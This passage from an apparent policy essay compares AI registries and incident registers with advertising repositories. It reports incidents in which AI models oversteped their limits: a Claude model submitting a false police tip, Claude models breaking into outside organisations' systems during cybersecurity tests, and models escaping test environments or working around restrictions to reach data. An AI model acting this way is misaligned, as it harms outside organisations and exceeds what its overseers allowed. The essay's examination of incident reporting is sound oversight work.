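An example shows how much of Article 39 the AI Act database reproduces. Suppose an invented company, Siftly GmbH, sells Siftly, a program that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain uses it in Germany and Austria.

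| Field in an advertising repository | Nearest information in Siftly's database entry |
| --- | --- |
| The advertisement itself | A description of Siftly and its purpose, but not the program |
| Person on whose behalf it ran | Siftly GmbH, as the provider |
| Person who paid | None; the supermarket does not appear |
| Period | Whether Siftly is still on the market |
| Targeting | A short description of the data Siftly uses and how it works |
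| People reached, by Member State | Germany and Austria, but no number of applicants |

The database's most serious omission is the supermarket that uses Siftly. Private employers generally don't have to register as users, although a city council would. An applicant whom the supermarket rejects can't learn from the database that Siftly ranked her, and a researcher can't tell whether the program has assessed 500 people or 5 million. While the law was under negotiation, AlgorithmWatch (2023), a non-profit that studies automated decisions, argued that public information on the use of such systems would help people identify abuses.

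Siftly's entry would also link to its instructions for use and include a declaration that it complies with the AI Act. Advertising repositories contain no such declaration, and checking one is much harder than checking an advertisement. A researcher can test a repository with only a screenshot from somebody's feed, by looking up the advertisement it shows. To test Siftly for bias, she would need access to the program to submit pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's name. If Siftly consistently ranked applications with one name lower, she would have good evidence of discrimination.

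Even then, she would learn only how the current version behaves. If Siftly GmbH stated that it had trained the program on 2 million applications when the true number was 200,000, her results might be the same. If it stated that an earlier version had passed a bias test, she couldn't repeat the test without that version. The public couldn't check most of the information in McKernon and colleagues' registry either, such as the number of operations used in training or the developer's security measures.

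An authority with legal powers can check more than outsiders can. The 2026 amendments let the AI Office order companies to give it access to the AI systems it supervises, explain them and retain relevant documents. It can also inspect their premises. For claims about training and internal testing, a confidential filing that inspectors check is therefore more useful than a public one that nobody can check.

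Publishing such claims could still be useful, because an employee who knows the true figure can contradict a public statement but may never see a confidential filing. This benefit probably outweighs the risk of publishing the general sources of Siftly's training data, but not the risk of publishing instructions for making a powerful model help with a weapon.

### Who should keep the record

Article 39 leaves each platform in charge of its own repository, which let X delay searches and Meta clean up what officials saw. For political advertisements, the EU is trying a central repository instead. The Commission opened a pilot version on 12 October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026). Its entries are to include the sponsor, any use of AI for targeting and, unlike Article 39 entries, the amount spent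 and whether the money came from inside or outside the EU. Use of the repository is voluntary for now, and the Commission has not announced when it will become compulsory.

In the United States, *A Standard for Universal Digital Ad Transparency*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, proposed that the Federal Trade Commission keep the advertising data of all major platforms in public databases for up to seven years. A platform would have to take part if it let advertisers target narrow groups, ran advertisements without human review or reached more than a third of American adults. Its main practical argument is that every platform records its data differently, so researchers waste a lot of effort making the data comparable before they can study it.

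Public authorities can also run bad archives. The Knight paper gives a US example, which has much the same fault as X's repository. US broadcasters have had to keep public files on political advertisements since 1965, and many now upload them to a government website. To find a file, users have to pick a station, then a year, then a candidate. The files are PDFs in no standard format and do not show what the advertisement said. Some arrive late, and stations have to keep them for only two years.

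A central archive would still prevent some of the problems with Article 39. If platforms had to send each advertisement to a public authority when it first ran, they could not later erase the entry or slow down searches. Officials in Japan could then have found the scam advertisements that Meta had deleted, provided the law did not require their content to be hidden after removal. But the authority would not know about advertisements that platforms never sent, so somebody would still have to compare the archive with users' feeds.

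McKernon and colleagues also argue that governments should run AI registries because the officials who do so will learn enough about AI to write better rules. They warn against outsourcing the work, citing the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft. However, centralising a confidential registry would put the secrets of every leading developer in one place, where a single break-in could expose them all. Centralising advertising repositories does not carry this risk because advertisements are already public.

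That is a reason to limit what the registry collects, but part of it could still be public. McKernon and colleagues point out that the EU's chemicals register publishes how companies classify and label a substance but keeps its full composition and manufacturing process confidential. A registry of AI models could similarly publish a model's developer, purpose, version and release date, and let only inspectors see the details of its training and its most sensitive test results.

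## Registers of AI incidents and archives of AI outputs

A developer knows that its model exists, so a law can at least oblige it to register the model. Incidents are harder to register because, unlike advertisements, they are not recorded automatically. When a platform sells an advertisement, its software records the buyer, the dates and the audience, because the platform needs these details to run the campaign and send the bill. When an AI system causes harm, somebody has to notice the harm, realise that an AI system contributed to it, decide that it counts as an incident and report it. Some incidents are missed at each step. If people notice half of them, correctly classify half of those and report half of the ones they classify correctly, the register will contain one incident in eight.

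### Who reports, and who can read the reports

The best-known public register, the AI Incident Database, depends on volunteers and the press. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the database, which opened in 2020. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and editors group reports about the same event into one incident. An alleged harm or near-harm qualifies even if no company has admitted fault. This works for events that journalists hear about, such as a fraud with a cloned voice, but works badly for those that only a developer could find in its logs. A rise in entries may mean only that reporters have become more interested in AI.

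The EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) can reach the events in the logs, but they cover fewer kinds of harm and give the public much less to read:

| | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | What the public can read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Alleged harm or near-harm involving AI | None | All published entries |
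| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days after the provider becomes aware, or less for the gravest cases | No public register of reports |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the general-purpose models with the greatest risks, to the AI Office | The same serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | No public register of reports |
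| California | Developers of the most powerful models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, plus some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |

Article 73 will have little to work on until the rules on high-risk fields start in December 2027.

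There are good reasons to keep some reports confidential. A report may describe an unfixed security flaw, and companies may report less if every report attracts press coverage. But confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking whether the register is complete.

An authority could estimate how many incidents its register is missing by comparing it with the volunteers' database. Suppose the official register has 40 incidents for one year, the volunteers have 50 that companies should have reported, and 10 appear in both. The official register then contains a fifth of the volunteers' incidents. If it also contains a fifth of all incidents, the true total is about 200. Biologists estimate wild animal populations in much the same way. The estimate would probably be too low, since spectacular incidents are more likely than obscure ones to appear in both lists. The authority could publish the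 estimate without disclosing any individual report.

### Why entries arrive late

In July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, where on 18 July the model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned about this false tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to them, and they had had no reason to suspect that an AI model had written it.

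The laws in the table would probably not have revealed the case sooner. The tip injured nobody and never reached an investigator, so it does not seem to meet the EU's or California's definition. Even in a more serious case, the 15 days start only when the company learns of the incident, so a developer that rarely checks its logs can report very late without missing the deadline.

Four more serious incidents show how much detection depends on thorough checking. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the company started looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed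 a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while preparing files for the outside evaluator METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

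These events support disclosing incidents publicly, because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a competitor to look for incidents of its own. A confidential report to a regulator would have had that effect only if the regulator had passed on the warning.

When disclosure is voluntary, however, the company chooses which details to publish. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites or worked around restrictions to reach data. It withholds the names of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the four break-ins. That seems right, but if a law covers only severe incidents, the public must rely on companies to describe the rest voluntarily.

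An incident register would therefore need some fields that Article 39 lacks. It should give separate dates for the event, its discovery and the report, so that readers can tell poor detection from slow disclosure. It should also state how many transcripts the developer searched, since finding nothing in 481 million is much more reassuring than finding nothing in a thousand.

### ChatGPT's advertisements

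A provider can store every answer its AI gives without anyone having to notice it first, because its own computers produce the answers. Publishing them is harder. ChatGPT is a useful test case because Article 39 will soon apply to part of what its users see.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* that advertisements would reach 31 European countries the following week, but only on its Free and Go plans. On 31 August the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, reports that OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU and has until the end of December to comply.

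OpenAI does not seem to have opened its repository yet. On 5 October, Constantin's *OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation* (2026) described it as still to come. *CHO-Bench* (2026), a study of how context affects the ranking of advertisements in chatbots, cites a "ChatGPT Ads Library", but this is on a personal web page, not OpenAI's site. The official repository could be large, because over 100,000 advertisers worldwide had used OpenAI's advertising system by 21 October, according to the company's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

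Outside researchers have already studied ChatGPT's advertisements without a repository. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an experiment by Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa, who created 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial groups. They collected 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers in more than 127,000 conversations. Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to see advertisements. The odds of seeing one fell by about 2% for each extra $1,000 of median household income, which would compound to a reduction of roughly 64% over a difference of $50,000.

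The experiment could not explain the pattern. Advertisers might have targeted poorer people, OpenAI's system might have favoured them, or the simulated conversations might have differed. A repository would help test only the first possibility, since it shows an advertiser's targeting but not the incomes of the people reached.

Conversations also make it harder to say what counts as targeting. OpenAI says it keeps conversations private from advertisers. But Constantin reports that OpenAI is testing a new format in the United States in which its system assesses whether a conversation is emotionally vulnerable or sensitive before showing an advertisement. It is unclear whether this assessment counts as a targeting parameter that the repository must disclose. If it doesn't, nobody could use the repository to find out whether advertisements for sleep drinks appear beside conversations about depression.

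The DSA might not prohibit that kind of targeting either. Its ban on advertisements targeted with sensitive personal data applies to online platforms, but the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT Ads hits $1B annualised*. MLex's *OpenAI ads’ use of sensitive information questioned by EU lawmaker Gozi* (2026) reports that Sandro Gozi, a member of the European Parliament, has asked whether existing EU rules can prevent such targeting.

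There is also some doubt about which conversations the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that it rests on ChatGPT's search function, although many chats involve no web search. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries. Applying Article 39 only to those queries would be a strained reading, because the decision does not appear to separate search from ChatGPT's other functions. Under that reading, OpenAI could leave out advertisements shown beside the other 54%. On either reading, the repository will not include ChatGPT's answers, only its advertisements.

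### The privacy objection

Suppose Dozewell's advertisement appears below an answer in ChatGPT. The user had asked whether she could take a herbal sleep drink with her antidepressant, and mentioned her age, her dose and her recent divorce. Dozewell paid for the advertisement and wanted strangers to see it. A single repository entry can cover all 412,000 people it reached without including information about any of them. ChatGPT wrote the answer for one person, using what she had told it in private. The answer has no sponsor, the closest thing it has to targeting criteria is her question, and it reached only her.

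Article 39 keeps recipients' personal data out of the repository, which is easy when the data is separate from the advertisement. A chatbot's answer mixes personal data with the advice itself. If an archive kept the drug and dose from an answer to a woman about her medication, it would publish part of her medical history, but if it removed them, a researcher could no longer judge whether the advice was safe.

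Removing only a user's name from a chatbot conversation would not protect her. In 2006 the internet company AOL released the searches of about 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified one of them, a woman in Georgia, from her searches. Chatbot conversations often contain much more detail than searches.

The archive would also be enormous. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so if each received only ten answers a week, it would grow by 12 billion entries a week.

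The objection is much weaker for material that users publish themselves. Paying users can create custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with added instructions and documents, and share them with every registered user. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that custom GPTs meet the DSA's definition of an online platform, while private prompts do not, because nobody disseminates them to the public. A custom GPT that poses as a doctor is more like an advertisement than a private answer, since one person made it for many strangers. A public archive could record its maker, description and number of users without including anyone's conversations.

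### Alternatives to a full archive

Leerssen's *The Soap Box as a Black Box* (2020) addresses a similar problem with the software that selects posts for social media users. It proposes giving the public anonymised, high-level data on what this software recommends, through a searchable page or an API. This would work much like an ad archive, because many users see the same post and the record can count how many saw it. But few people receive the same answer from a chatbot, so a public record of answers would have to consist mostly of totals.

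Such totals can be informative. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The figure showed the scale of the problem more clearly than any collection of individual answers could have, without identifying anyone. But it did not show whether ChatGPT's replies helped those people, and outsiders could not check how OpenAI had classified the conversations. A regulator could set the definitions and have an auditor repeat the count.

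A random sample would let researchers read the answers themselves. It would work well for common faults, as it would for advertisements, but badly for rare ones. If one answer in 10,000 contains dangerous medical advice, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. Researchers would need about a million answers to expect 100 examples. Software could do most of the reading, as in Anthropic's search of its transcripts, but the sample would still be full of private details, so it could not be public.

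Vetted researchers might be able to obtain samples of AI outputs under Article 40 of the DSA. AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40 to investigate whether Google's AI-written summaries draw readers away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. They also argue that OpenAI's duty to assess risks could extend to the chat function as a "related system". If the Commission agrees, researchers will have a stronger case for requesting samples of ordinary chats.

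Outsiders can avoid the privacy problem by asking chatbots their own questions. In 2023 AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked Microsoft's Bing Chat about elections in Switzerland and two German states. About a third of the answers contained factual errors, including wrong election dates. Anyone can publish such questions and answers in full, ask other chatbots the same questions, and ask them again after an update. This method depends the least of the four on the provider's cooperation.

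It shows how a chatbot answers testers, but real users may get different answers after weeks of conversation or because the system remembers things about them. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) lists limited observability and the difficulty of building representative samples among the problems of testing personalised systems from outside. Providers could also correct the answers to known test questions and leave similar errors uncorrected, much as Meta did with scams in Japan. Testers should therefore publish some questions and keep others secret until they have used them.

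Donated conversations come closest to what real users experience. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao and colleagues gave people free access to a chatbot in return for sharing their conversations, and collected a million of them. Researchers could read whole exchanges and see, for example, whether a chatbot eventually complied when a user asked for something harmful five times. But donors choose to take part, and people planning a fraud or hiding an illness are unlikely to do so. Donors may also reveal secrets about friends who never agreed to share them.

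Donated conversations could still help to check the provider's own figures. If 1,000 volunteers gave their chatbot conversations to an auditor, who alone would need to read them, the auditor could look for them in the pool from which the provider draws its samples and calculates its statistics. If 200 conversations were missing, the provider would have to explain why. ÖIAT tests advertising repositories in the same way, by searching them for advertisements that appeared in users' feeds.
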